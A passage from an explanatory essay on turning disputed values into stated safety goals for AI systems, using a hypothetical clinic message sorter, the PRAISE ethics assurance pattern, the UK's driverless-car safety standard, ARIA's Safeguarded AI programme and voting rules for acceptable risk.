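| Facts | The nurse will keep reading unflagged messages, or will stop within months | Settle it, for example with planted test messages |
| Which harms count | Only physical harm counts, or so does a day of worry without a reply | Show how many patients worry, and how badly |
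| How much risk is acceptable | 1 late message in 1,000 is low enough, or it should be 1 in 10,000 | Show what each limit would cost |
| Who bears the risk | Only the overall rate matters, or patients who write in other languages must be just as safe | Show the rate for each group |
| Whether benefits can offset harm | Faster answers for thousands of patients justify one more late urgent message, or they never could | Show the size of the gain and of the harm |

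Evidence can settle only the disagreement about facts. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, separate the claim that a system meets a threshold from the claim that the threshold is the right one. An inspector can measure whether a lift's cables would hold a hundred times the heaviest load, but no measurement shows whether that margin is enough. Anyone who calls the lift "safe enough" is relying on a value judgement about the margin. Google DeepMind postponed this kind of judgement when it left society to judge how severe a harm must be.

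In practice the two kinds of claim are harder to separate, as Kaas and Habli concede, because two people can read the same results and disagree about whether they are sufficient. The clinic needs about 3,000 urgent messages without a late one because it chose 95% confidence, but its records can't show whether that is the right level. A more cautious patient could want 99%, which takes about 4,600 messages, or 575 days instead of 375.

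Knowing what people disagree about can save the clinic a lot of work. If patients object that people who write in Polish face a higher risk, checking another 3,000 messages will only measure the difference more precisely. Facts can resolve other objections. A patient who opposes the sorter because "a machine shouldn't answer my questions" may drop the objection on learning that it sends no replies.

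### An ethics case for a robo-taxi

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, extend the safety case to cover disagreements about values. Their pattern, called PRAISE, is a reusable template in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top-level claim is that using the system for its stated purpose, in its stated setting, will be ethically acceptable. Use is acceptable if the people the system affects "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it".

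This definition comes from the social contract tradition in philosophy, which holds that a rule is justified if free and equal people would agree to it. In T. M. Scanlon's version, the rule must be one that nobody could reasonably reject. Porter and colleagues make the claim about use because it then covers both unethical development, which careful users can't make up for, and misuse of a system that its developers built well.

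Their example is a hypothetical fleet of driverless taxis that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. The writer of the safety case starts by listing the groups the service affects and recording what each group gains and risks, and how the service limits its freedom.

| Group | Benefits | Risks | Possible limits on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | The car collects a drunken group when someone is riding alone at night |
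| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets and cleaner air | Injury, filming by the cars' cameras, worse detection of people unlike those in the training data | The service pushes them to change their daily habits |
| Human taxi drivers | None without compensation | Loss of work | They can't stop or avoid a car that malfunctions |
| Developer and operator | Income | Legal claims, financial loss, damage to reputation | Outside this part of the argument |

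The case has to support each entry. For a benefit, it has to establish what kind it is, how likely it is and how much it matters to the group, and somebody has to keep checking that the group receives it. Hazards get the same treatment, with severity in place of importance. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's rule that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits", so the operator couldn't use the hope of cleaner air to excuse a measured rate of collisions.

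Autonomy here means people's capacity to live by their own reasons, and the pattern considers it only for those in direct contact with the system. The case has to show five things:

1. The system does not unduly push people into doing things.
2. It does not deceive or misinform them.
3. It responds to the features of a situation that they think should matter, such as a lone passenger's wish not to share the car.
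4. They can give informed consent or opt out. Where that isn't feasible, as with pedestrians, a trustworthy regulator can consent for them.
5. They can physically stop or avoid the system, or it can stop safely by itself.

A supporting part of the case covers transparency. People need enough true, relevant and clear information to judge all these claims.

### How the groups' gains and losses are weighed

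The next part of the argument, which Porter and colleagues call justice, brings the entries together. They first rule out combinations of gains and losses that they consider wrong whatever the total benefit. No group may bear only risk, no group that takes a risk for a minimal benefit may go without compensation, and nobody at risk may have their autonomy unduly limited. If the operator can't eliminate such a combination by changing the cars, their use or the streets, it should not deploy the cars.

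This rule can change the decision. Suppose 10,000 passengers each save £100 a year, and 50 taxi drivers each lose £10,000. The passengers gain £1 million and the drivers lose £500,000, so the service passes a test of total benefit. Under PRAISE, the service is unacceptable until somebody compensates the drivers. The passengers could pay the £500,000 through higher fares and still save £50 each. Compensation works less well for physical harm, because a pedestrian who has died can't be compensated.

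The case then has to show that the service does not entrench existing inequalities. Passengers might benefit on average while disabled people can't get into the cars. If the service displaces cheaper transport, residents on low incomes might have to go further to find a ride they can afford.

Finally, specialists from several fields meet the affected groups or their trusted representatives. They compare their intuitions about the service with ethical principles and with technical, legal and financial facts, and propose changes wherever these conflict. The philosopher John Rawls described this back-and-forth as a search for "reflective equilibrium". It ends when nobody would have to make a further unpalatable compromise to endorse the result. In the robo-taxi example, people might agree to the service on these conditions:

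- The council publishes air-quality measurements and reconsiders the service if the air is worse than an agreed limit.
- The streets become safer for vulnerable pedestrians.
- The developer and operator guarantee passengers' privacy.
- Taxi drivers receive retraining or other work.

A safety case can include conditions like these as goals or assumptions, with a measurement for each. Residents can later use the air-quality limit, for example, to check whether the council has kept its side of the agreement.

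### The trial on a clinical voice agent

The pattern was first tried on a real system with Dora, a voice agent that telephones hospital patients for routine conversations, such as a check after cataract surgery. Dora was in routine use at 12 NHS trusts (the bodies that run England's public hospitals). In early results, it picked up 94% of the patients an eye doctor would have been concerned about. This figure measures Dora's accuracy, but whether missing the other 6% is acceptable is a value judgement.

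Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) report the interim findings in *Ethics in conversation*. The team had three researchers from the University of York and three people from Ufonia, which makes Dora, with early help from two others. They worked through the parts of the argument in four workshops. Patient representatives, frontline clinicians and regulators were to join later workshops, so in these four the developer and the pattern's inventors spoke for most of the people affected.

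Even this small group found conflicts between the interests of patients, clinicians and hospitals.

| Subject | In favour of Dora | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Control of calls | It can call 80 patients at the same time | A clinician can't step into 80 calls at once |
| Clinicians' work | It removes repetitive calls | The remaining cases are all difficult, which could speed up burnout, and trainees lose practice |
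| Responsibility | Hospitals can deliver more care with few staff | Clinicians may get the blame for a system they did not choose and barely control |
| Patients who can't use it | Average follow-up time fell from six weeks towards a target of three to four, which may free staff for them | People who speak little English or have cognitive impairments may get worse care |

Kaas and colleagues also proposed remedies, including letting patients choose a call from a person, giving them a number to ring with concerns, clarifying who is responsible for mistakes, and spending some of the hospital's or Ufonia's gains on staff. Each proposal answers a particular group's objection, but the team does not say that any hospital adopted them.

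The team was least able to settle what counts as an "undue" limit on autonomy. Individual clinicians could not consent to Dora, but NHS departments and national bodies already decide many procedures without asking each clinician. This could mean either that Dora's limits are normal or that clinicians already have too little say. The team assumed these limits were not undue when it found no clearly unacceptable combination of gains and losses, so a clinician who disputes that assumption has no reason to accept the finding.

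The team also had no common scale for comparing a patient's shorter wait with a clinician's loss of control. Money doesn't measure either one well, and neither do quality-adjusted life years, which health economists use to combine length and quality of life. Kaas and colleagues leave the comparison to future work with everyone affected.

A survey of patients can't fill this gap. In an earlier study the team cites, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave Dora a median score of 9 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend it. This is good evidence that many patients like the calls, but it doesn't show that the rest have no reasonable objection, and it leaves out people who couldn't take the call at all.

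Porter and colleagues proposed judging the pattern by whether people can complete it, whether it reveals issues that other methods miss, and whether it leads to changes that make a system fairer. The trial gives some support on the first two points. The team reports that the workshops drew attention to clinicians' autonomy, which the team might otherwise have overlooked, but the trial had no comparison group, so this is the team's own impression. In August 2026, the University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* page still showed only Dora as an example of the pattern in action. Others may have used the pattern without appearing there, but the public evidence for it comes mainly from one interim trial by its inventors and the developer.

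### Why "safe" stays vague

Even if the wider workshops take place and everyone agrees that the sorter must be "safe", they may mean different things by the word. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, compare the problem to a puzzle about a heap of sand. If someone removes one grain at a time, the heap eventually stops being a heap, but no particular grain seems to make the difference. Similarly, if a clinic is safe with 1 late message in 1,000, it hardly seems unsafe with 1 in 999.

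Philosophers disagree about where this vagueness comes from, and Dobbe and colleagues link each explanation to a common approach in AI.

| Explanation | Approach in AI | What the approach leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A sharp boundary exists, but people don't know where it is | Learn people's preferences from their behaviour | Behaviour may be hard to observe, or observing it may invade people's privacy |
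| Values differ too much for any single ranking to capture them | Respect those who refuse the system | Refusal alone doesn't produce a fairer alternative |
| Each community fixes the boundary by how it uses the word | Measure outcomes against an agreed definition of fairness | Different communities may use different definitions |

The clinic could write "at most 1 late message in 1,000" instead of "safe". That makes the goal testable, but somebody still has to choose the number, decide which symptoms count as urgent and choose whose waiting times to measure. Dobbe and colleagues argue that these choices can't be made mathematically, because they are about whose interests the system serves. That is a good reason not to treat a precise threshold as neutral. A threshold is still useful, since patients can dispute "1 in 1,000" much more easily than "safe".

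Some choices stay hard even when everyone knows the facts. Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of "parity" from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are on a par if they are comparable in importance, but neither is better and they are not equal. For example, someone might have to choose between a sorter that shortens waits and an extra receptionist who knows the patients by name. If the two were equally valuable, making the sorter one minute faster would settle the choice. If it doesn't, the options weren't equal, and measuring the waiting times more precisely won't settle it either.

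Choices of this kind come up throughout development. Consulting more groups makes the clinic's decision more legitimate but agreement harder to reach. Using patients' ages might help the sorter catch more urgent messages, but some patients will object to a queue that depends on age. Once the sorter is in use, people need both "exit" and "voice", terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. Patients have exit if they can phone the clinic instead without losing anything, and voice if their complaints can change how the sorter works.

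Dobbe and colleagues conclude that developers must keep channels for dissent open throughout a system's life, and that if dissent persists during design, not building the system must remain an option. They also call deliberation the goal of AI safety rather than just a means to it. That goes too far for a clinic, because a patient with chest pain needs a nurse to read the message, however well the discussion is run. They also give no rule for when a discussion has gone on long enough, and until it ends the clinic keeps its old practice, under which 146 urgent messages a year are late.

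PRAISE gives a team a point at which to decide, and continuing dissent can correct that decision later. The two approaches are therefore more compatible than their different starting points suggest. Kaas and colleagues already expect a team to review its case after deployment, and an objection that nobody raised in the workshops would be a good reason to do so.

### Who judges what is reasonable

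PRAISE depends heavily on the word "reasonably". Porter and colleagues count an objection as reasonable only if it would be justified coming from someone looking for an outcome that others with the same aim could also accept. They don't require that nobody objects, because somebody can object to any decision. A taxi driver who wants to ban all competitors fails this test, while one who wants retraining probably passes.

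This gives the people running the process a lot of power. A company that pays for the workshops could dismiss an objection as unreasonable because it would be expensive to address, then report that no reasonable objection remains. Porter and colleagues recognise that those with "the deepest pockets" could dominate. They want the most vulnerable groups at risk to be adequately represented, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion on what participants could justify to everyone. These precautions are sensible, but they don't settle who appoints the independent person, or whether that person can stop a deployment or only advise against it.

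Rawls had a different remedy for self-interest. He imagined people choosing rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. With this approach, the clinic's staff and patients would have to judge the sorter as if each might turn out to be the nurse, the manager or a patient who doesn't write English. Porter and colleagues doubt that real participants can do this. They think holding people to a shared aim is more practical, but admit that both approaches rely on the fiction that people always act for moral reasons.

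Reflective equilibrium can also give a different answer from the definition, because it ends when the participants can endorse the result, while the definition covers everyone affected, including people who are absent. A tired nurse might endorse a plan that she could reasonably have rejected, and a supplier might refuse a fair plan because it dislikes the cost. Agreement in a workshop is therefore evidence that a plan is acceptable, but not proof, and the safety case should record who took part and what they knew.

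Other critics object to starting from principles at all. Porter and colleagues cite Luke Munn's complaint that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated from engineering and toothless. They reply that their pattern defines its terms, gives trade-offs an explicit place in the argument and leaves room for detailed work such as checking training data. They also expect principles to gain force as regulators adopt them, but that prediction doesn't answer the charge that nobody enforces them now. Some critics think each hard case needs its own judgement, and Porter and colleagues reply that applying principles also takes judgement. They claim only that their principles are a credible way to reach acceptable uses, not that the principles are necessary or sufficient.

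The standard becomes harder to meet as the list of affected people grows. Porter and colleagues ask whether the list should include the miners who dig up the minerals for computer chips, the workers who label training images, and future generations. Leaving them out keeps the case manageable but could become "wilful myopia", while including them could block almost any deployment. For example, if a village near a mine suffers pollution and gets nothing in return, the robo-taxi service is unacceptable until someone compensates the village. Porter and colleagues do not say whom to include, so whoever writes the case has to choose, and to defend the choice as they would any other system boundary.

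### When both objections are reasonable

Sometimes a change can meet both objections. Some of Dora's patients may reasonably want a person to call them, while others reasonably want to avoid a six-week wait. A hospital can have staff call patients who ask and use Dora for the rest, as long as few enough people ask.

For a harder case, suppose again that both of the year's late messages are among the 146 urgent ones not in English. The clinic could prevent both delays by flagging every message not in English, but the extra flags would delay three urgent messages in English.

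| | Keep the sorter as it is | Flag everything not in English |
|---|---|---|
| Late messages not in English | 2 of 146 (about 14 per 1,000) | 0 of 146 |
| Late messages in English | 0 of 2,774 | 3 of 2,774 (about 1 per 1,000) |
| Total | 2 | 3 |

Patients who write in other languages can object to the present version because they bear all the risk. The change would make more people wait and take the clinic just over its limit of 1 in 1,000, so patients who write in English can object to it. Both objections are reasonable, and both groups agree on the numbers.

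Adding up the late messages favours the present version. Comparing the risk to a single message in each group favours the change, because 14 per 1,000 is a much higher risk than 1 per 1,000. But this second method would favour the change even if it delayed 30 messages in English, since their rate would still be only about 11 per 1,000. Few people would accept 30 late messages to prevent two. Porter and colleagues want a fair distribution to take account of existing disadvantages, which supports the change when it results in one extra late message. They give no rule for how many extra late messages would be too many.

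Read literally, their definition could make things worse for everyone. If either group can reasonably reject the version the clinic wants to deploy, deploying it is unacceptable, and the clinic returns to reading messages in order of arrival. About 50 in 1,000 urgent messages were late under that practice. If the rate was similar for both groups, both would be worse off than under either version of the sorter. The test does not apply to the old practice because the claim is only about the decision to deploy.

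The clinic can correct this by naming the alternatives in its top-level claim. It would then have to show that nobody could reasonably reject the chosen version in favour of another that the clinic could afford, including the old practice. This test rules out the old practice and any version that is worse for both groups. If two versions are still on a par, the medical director has to choose between them without proof that the choice is right. The group that loses should get written reasons and a way to reopen the decision if, for example, there turn out to be ten extra late messages instead of three.

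## How can conflicting views be turned into stated goals?

If two versions of the sorter are equally defensible, the medical director can pick one. The losing group is more likely to accept the result if it agreed to the procedure beforehand. A legislature or regulator can set the standard, citizens can deliberate about it, a voting rule can combine everyone's limits, or the safety case can record each group's limit and its dissent. An organisation can use several of these methods in turn, as the British government has done for driverless cars.

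### A standard set by Parliament

Before Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, consulted on how safe a driverless car should be. They offered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause accidents, or safer overall than the average driver. All respondents wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but beyond that they disagreed. The Law Commissions therefore recommended that a minister publish the standard, according to the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026).

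Parliament made the first option the minimum. The Act requires the transport secretary to write a Statement of Safety Principles aimed at making the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads safer than they would be without the cars. The transport secretary must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and the cause of road safety, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the statement before it takes effect.

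In its June 2026 draft, the department set the standard at "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. It argued that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that going beyond a planned United Nations regulation would delay the cars and their benefits. These are practical reasons for choosing the minimum, but they don't show that it is high enough. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought it was too low, and the consultancy DG Cities had found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. The department also cites Waymo's research, in which the company's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles in the United States. It takes this as a sign that the cars outperform the average driver, which is a lower bar than outperforming a careful and competent one.

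The department's draft sets out ten principles, mostly about behaviour that examiners can test in advance, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. It contains no numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department says that small trials can't produce enough data to test such a target, that safety varies between types of road, and that collision figures arrive only after the cars are in use. The clinic has the same difficulty with late messages, which are rare.

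The department assumes that a fleet will be safe enough if each car behaves like a careful driver. Waymo's experience in the San Francisco power cut suggests how this assumption could fail. Waiting for confirmation was a sensible precaution for each car, but many cars waiting at once added to the congestion.

Under Principle 6, the cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A manufacturer therefore couldn't use fewer injuries among passengers to excuse many more among cyclists, although the draft does not define "disproportionate". In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne argue that the next principle, under which cars should be "considerate around" people most at risk, sounds weaker than careful and competent driving. By contrast, the trade association techUK, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by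 the government*, supports both the standard and the use of behaviours instead of numbers, but asks for more guidance.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The standard will not be final until the department has analysed the responses and won Parliament's approval. A national standard also does not settle who decides when the cars arrive in a particular city. *London is the big test for driverless cars* (Wolmar, 2026) welcomes a London Assembly report calling for more local democratic accountability, because central government rather than Transport for London controls the timetable.

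### What 84 people made of the standard

The department also paid for research into what the public understood by "careful and competent". The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each place. The 84 participants questioned an expert, sorted cards describing road incidents and discussed what evidence would convince them. They also answered surveys before and after the workshops.

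Most participants supported the standard throughout, but many found the wording unclear. One driver in Stirling called it "too vague and subjective to be a reliable benchmark". A non-driver in Norfolk wanted "excellent" instead. Participants described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than casualty statistics. The department cites this to support its behavioural principles. Participants trusted independent certification and real-world results most, and distrusted information directly from manufacturers.

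Separate workshops brought out a disagreement that a mixed group might have hidden. Most drivers thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent. None of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed, and they described feeling unsafe near their homes. Accident statistics mainly reinforced what people already believed. Some thought the number of deaths and serious injuries was proportionate to the amount of driving, while others thought it was high.

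Participants accepted the standard only when it was clear to them that it was higher than an average driver's, which the researchers illustrated with a graph. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison may have encouraged more support than the words alone would have. They also recommend criteria under which only the very best drivers count as careful and competent, while the department's draft says only that such drivers are better than average. A participant who agreed to the stricter standard hasn't necessarily agreed to the looser one. A safety case that cites public support should therefore state exactly what people were told.

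The researchers did not try to measure national opinion, and they recommend testing the wording on a representative sample. Their workshops are better evidence of what people mean and why they object than of how many people hold each view.

### Three settings for the sorter

The clinic can make the sorter more or less cautious. A more cautious sorter flags more messages, so it misses fewer urgent ones but raises more false alarms. Suppose the clinic has hired enough cover that nurses open every flagged message on time. Then the only late messages are those the sorter fails to flag.

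| Setting | Late urgent messages | False alarms a day | Patients accept at most 1 late per 1,000 | Nurses accept at most 50 alarms | Managers accept at most 20 alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 per 1,000 (less than one a year) | 120 | Yes | No | No |
| B | 0.8 per 1,000 (about two a year) | 40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | 3 per 1,000 (about nine a year) | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |

With one vote for each group, the result depends on the rule:

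| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Every group must accept the setting | None |
| The setting with the most approvals wins | B and C tie, with two each |
| Patients can veto a setting, then the most approvals wins | A and B remain, and B wins by two to one |
| Managers can veto a setting, then the most approvals wins | C |
| Both patients and managers have a veto | None |

Giving patients a veto produces a clear answer, but the clinic has to justify that choice. It could argue that a late message can injure a patient, while a false alarm takes up staff time. Managers might reply that false alarms keep staff away from other patients. The clinic can't settle that argument by appealing to the voting rule, because the choice of rule already favours one side.

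Deliberation might make the vote unnecessary. At three minutes per message, B's false alarms take two hours of nursing time a day and C's take half an hour. If the managers decided it was worth spending an extra hour and a half a day to prevent more than six late messages a year, they could raise their limit to 40, and all three groups would accept B.

Someone has to check the figures for each setting before anyone votes on them. Including the 8 urgent messages, A flags 128 messages a day, or about 13 an hour if the portal is open for ten hours. A morning peak of three times the average would bring 38 an hour, but one nurse can read only 20. The extra alarms could break the assumption that nurses respond in time. If nurses were late for 2 flagged messages in 1,000, as they were before the clinic hired cover, A's total could reach about 2.2 per 1,000. Patients who voted for A because it looked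 safest could then get a total nearly three times B's. B's 48 flags a day would peak at about 14 an hour, which one nurse can handle, although the clinic would have to raise the limit of 40 flags in its contracts.

A supplier could also fix the setting without asking anybody. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models an AI system as a voting rule, with stakeholders as voters and possible outputs as candidates. In this model, a dictatorship is a rule that always follows one voter's preferences. A system that ignores everyone's preferences may be even more extreme, because nobody's vote affects the outcome.

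### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has paid for work on this problem through a £59 million programme. The programme originally aimed to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check other AI systems against a mathematical model of their surroundings and a set of safety specifications. Somebody has to decide what those specifications should require. In October 2024, the call for proposals in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. It suggested several topics, including:

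- ways for representative groups to deliberate about safety specifications, acceptable risk thresholds and conditions for success
- voting or bargaining rules for groups whose goals and tolerance of risk can't be reconciled
- ways to find out a society's "risk curve", which relates the number of deaths in an accident to how often accidents at least that bad may happen

For example, people might accept, once every ten years, an accident that kills at least one person, but accept one that kills at least 100 people only once every 100,000 years. A single limit on average deaths can't express that preference.

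ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists the six teams it funded:

| Project | Leaders |
|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Cullen O'Keefe, Institute for Law & AI |
| Better formal models of society | Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, Meaning Alignment Institute |
| Governance of advanced AI research organisations | Alex Petropoulos, Centre for Future Generations |
| Checking AI safety while preserving privacy | Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe, University of Birmingham, and Yang Zhang, CISPA |
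| Combining people's safety preferences | Markus Brill, University of Warwick |
| Deliberation about AI specifications | Aviv Ovadya, AI & Democracy Foundation |

The last two projects are closest to the clinic's problem. Brill's team has since published a paper on voting rules for deciding which options a society should accept.

The programme around these teams has changed. By June 2026, ARIA had cancelled a plan to give £18 million to a non-profit that would develop the machine learning, according to the list of funded projects in its *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA called this part of a "strategic pivot" and now has a technical area for applications instead. The programme's stated aim is now to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems.

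The cancellation matters for the work on collective decisions. The 2024 call listed four kinds of useful output and gave the cancelled part of the programme as its example of a user for two of them: mathematical theories that could serve as specifications for training, and decision-making procedures that the non-profit could have written into its bylaws. Other organisations can still use the results, but ARIA can no longer count on that part of the programme to use them.

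### A veto that depends on numbers

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy et al., 2026) describes a voting rule in which each voter scores every option and says which ones are acceptable. The rule produces a list of the options that society accepts, which can contain all of them or none, and somebody else chooses from the list. This suits a safety case, where the clinic first needs to know which settings are acceptable and the medical director can then pick one.

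The paper gives three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. The first leads to a threshold, such as approval by two thirds of voters. Dong and colleagues prove that thresholds are the only rules that judge each option independently of the others, treat voters alike, treat equally rated options alike and never penalise an option for gaining an approval. A threshold gives the same result whether the objections come from scattered individuals or from one group that would bear most of the harm.

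For the second reason, they adapt a veto rule that Hervé Moulin developed in 1981. A group can block an option if nobody in the group accepts it and:

> share of all options that everyone in the group prefers to it > 1 − (group's votes ÷ all votes)

Suppose the clinic gives patients 40 votes, nurses 30 and managers 30. Patients prefer A to B and B to C, while nurses and managers prefer C to B and B to A.

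| Setting | Voters who reject it | Share of settings they all prefer | Share they must exceed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nurses and managers, 60 votes | Two thirds | 40% | They block it |
| B | Managers, 30 votes | One third | 70% | It remains |
| C | Patients, 40 votes | Two thirds | 60% | They block it |

Only B remains, even though patients have no special veto. But if each group had exactly a third of the votes, patients could block C only if they preferred more than two thirds of the settings to it. They prefer exactly two thirds, so C would remain as well. Moulin showed that any rule that guarantees groups more blocking power than their share of the votes will sometimes reject every option.

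The list of options also affects which settings each group can block. Suppose each group has a third of the votes and somebody adds setting D, with 0.5 late messages per 1,000 and 70 alarms. Patients now prefer three of the four settings, or 75%, to C, so they can block it. Nurses and managers block D, but adding it has still eliminated C. Whoever writes the list can therefore influence the result, so the clinic should agree on the settings before it collects votes.

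Dong and colleagues also propose a version in which a minority's blocking power depends on how many people approve the options it challenges. They tested rules on five datasets covering subjects such as elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral decisions. In every dataset, rules that could in theory violate one of the three principles did so in practice. These results are a good reason to choose the rule carefully, but they don't show that people on the losing side would accept the outcome.

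### Strategic answers

People can influence a vote by misstating their limits. Under a simple count of approvals, nurses who accept 50 alarms could claim to accept only 30, so B would lose their approval and C would win outright. If patients had an absolute veto, they could claim to accept only 0.5 late messages per 1,000, which would leave A as the only setting.

Neither claim works against the proportional veto in the example with 40, 30 and 30 votes. If patients claim to reject B, they still prefer only one setting to it. That is a third of the settings, and they need more than 60% to block B. If nurses claim to reject B, they and the managers together need more than 40%, but they also prefer only one setting to B. If nurses and managers had 70 votes between them, however, they would need just over 30%, so the nurses' false claim would let them block B.

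The clinic can also check some of the limits. It could test whether 50 alarms is realistic by running each setting for two weeks and measuring when nurses begin to fall behind. It can't measure whether a patient truly finds 1 late message in 1,000 acceptable, but it can ask for reasons, and someone who has invented a limit will often find it hard to explain.

### Averages that hide who bears the risk

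Suppose the clinic asks each group to score the settings from 0 to 10 and takes the average.

| Setting | Patients | Nurses | Managers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 10 | 7.3 |

Averaging the scores favors setting C, which gives staff quieter screens but puts the risk on patients, who dislike it and would have about nine late messages a year. Every rule has to trade one group's interests against another's, and an average at least counts all the scores. But the clinic doesn't have to let a high score for one group cancel a serious harm to another. It can publish the results for each group and require every setting to meet a minimum for each before it compares averages.

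The columns can also obscure small groups. About 5% of the clinic's urgent messages are not in English. If the patients who write them have 5% of the votes, the proportional veto gives them almost no protection. They can block a setting only if they prefer more than 95% of the options to it, which is impossible with fewer than 21 options. A separate limit in the goal, such as a maximum rate of late messages for the group, protects a group this small much better than a vote does.

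### Recording the limits and the dissent

After choosing B, the clinic can turn the limits B meets into goals: at most 1 late urgent message in 1,000, and at most 50 false alarms a day. It should also record the limit B does not meet.

| Group | Limit | Result with B | Entry in the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1 late per 1,000 | 0.8 | They accept. The clinic reopens the decision if the rate exceeds 1 |
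| Nurses | 50 alarms a day | 40 | They accept. The clinic reopens the decision if a week averages more than 50 |
| Managers | 20 alarms a day | 40 | They dissent, because the extra 20 alarms take an hour of nursing time. The clinic reviews the cost after six months |

The managers have still lost, but a later reader can see what they objected to and whether they were right. If the alarms took three hours instead of two, the managers could use that as evidence to reopen the decision. Without the entry, a new medical director might think everyone had agreed to B.

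The British government has published a record of this kind for driverless cars, though it accompanies a regulation rather than a safety case. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises responses to a call for evidence, giving the split on many questions and the reasons on each side. For example, 53 people or organisations answered a question about how the government would use the principles before cars are on the road. About 24 agreed, 12 disagreed and 17 were neutral. Some of those who disagreed thought the government relied too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny.

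Respondents largely supported the government's proposal for a principle on fairness between groups of road users, and the June draft includes one. The department also published the objection that "careful and competent" is too low a standard, along with its reasons for keeping that standard. The record would be more useful if it linked each position to a type of respondent. These percentages don't show whether the 12 who disagreed were cyclists' groups or insurers, so a reader can't see which groups would bear the risk those respondents were worried about.

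### Who is left out

A record can include only the views of people who answered. The call for evidence received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Eleven came from safety and road-user groups, nine from insurers and seven from developers or manufacturers. None came from a disability group, although Principle 7 singles out disabled people, among others, for protection. The workshops reached some people who would not have answered a 39-question survey. People who find travel difficult have a particular interest in driverless cars, but non-drivers in rural Norfolk were hard to recruit, partly because of the journey to the venue.

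One reply is that no procedure can include everybody, so organisers should actively look for the missing groups and adjust their methods. The Norfolk researchers, for example, could have held a workshop in a village. This is a stronger reply than saying that anyone could respond and that the transport secretary must consult organisations representing road users. An open invitation favours those with the time and staff to answer it, and an organisation for road users in general may not know what a blind pedestrian needs from a driverless car.

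The clinic's own vote would leave out patients who can't use the portal. These patients send no messages that could be late, but they may wait longer on the phone if nurses spend two hours a day on false alarms. A survey sent only through the portal would miss them, so receptionists could ask callers the same questions. The safety case could list any group the clinic failed to reach alongside those that accepted or dissented.

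## Does writing goals and assumptions down improve decisions?

The clinic's safety case contains goals, a register of assumptions, alarms and a record of who disagreed. Staff could have spent the hours this took reading patients' messages instead. Many people who write safety cases believe the work is worth the effort, but researchers have hardly tested that belief. The most detailed measurements come from a study with no comparison group, and most of the other evidence is interviews, project histories and opinion.

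### Why good comparisons are missing

In a report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases, which include safety cases and similar arguments about properties such as security. In a second report, in 2017, they asked what it would mean for assurance cases to "work" and drew seven claims from published work and interviews, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and that they improve how organisations allocate responsibility.

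Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, point out that the 2017 results rest entirely on a literature review and on people's accounts of their own work. The literature contained very little systematic research. Reports of successful projects, such as the Channel Tunnel, are "little more than detailed anecdotes". This criticism carries weight because all three work at the University of York, where Goal Structuring Notation originated, and Habli has helped develop several kinds of safety case.

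They also think the right question is whether a safety case is a better use of an organisation's money than alternatives such as following a detailed industry standard, rather than whether safety cases do any good. They sketch a study that would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a safety case, a log showing that every hazard carries a tolerable risk, and the documents that an aviation software standard requires. Researchers would first find out how well the engineers understood the ways their software could fail, then count safety events over five years.

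One plausible result, they suggest, is that a clearer argument would make little difference to conventional wheel-braking software but would reduce accidents with software that taxis an unmanned aircraft. If so, safety cases would help most with unfamiliar systems, which would be encouraging for AI. But nobody has run the study. Few managers would pay to justify the same system three times, and serious accidents are so rare that a trial would need a huge number of systems. For a comparison of two accident rates, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of systems in each group is:

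> n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose 1 system in 100 has a serious accident within five years, and safety cases halve that rate. A trial would need about 4,700 systems with safety cases and 4,700 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### A safety case for CERN's collider

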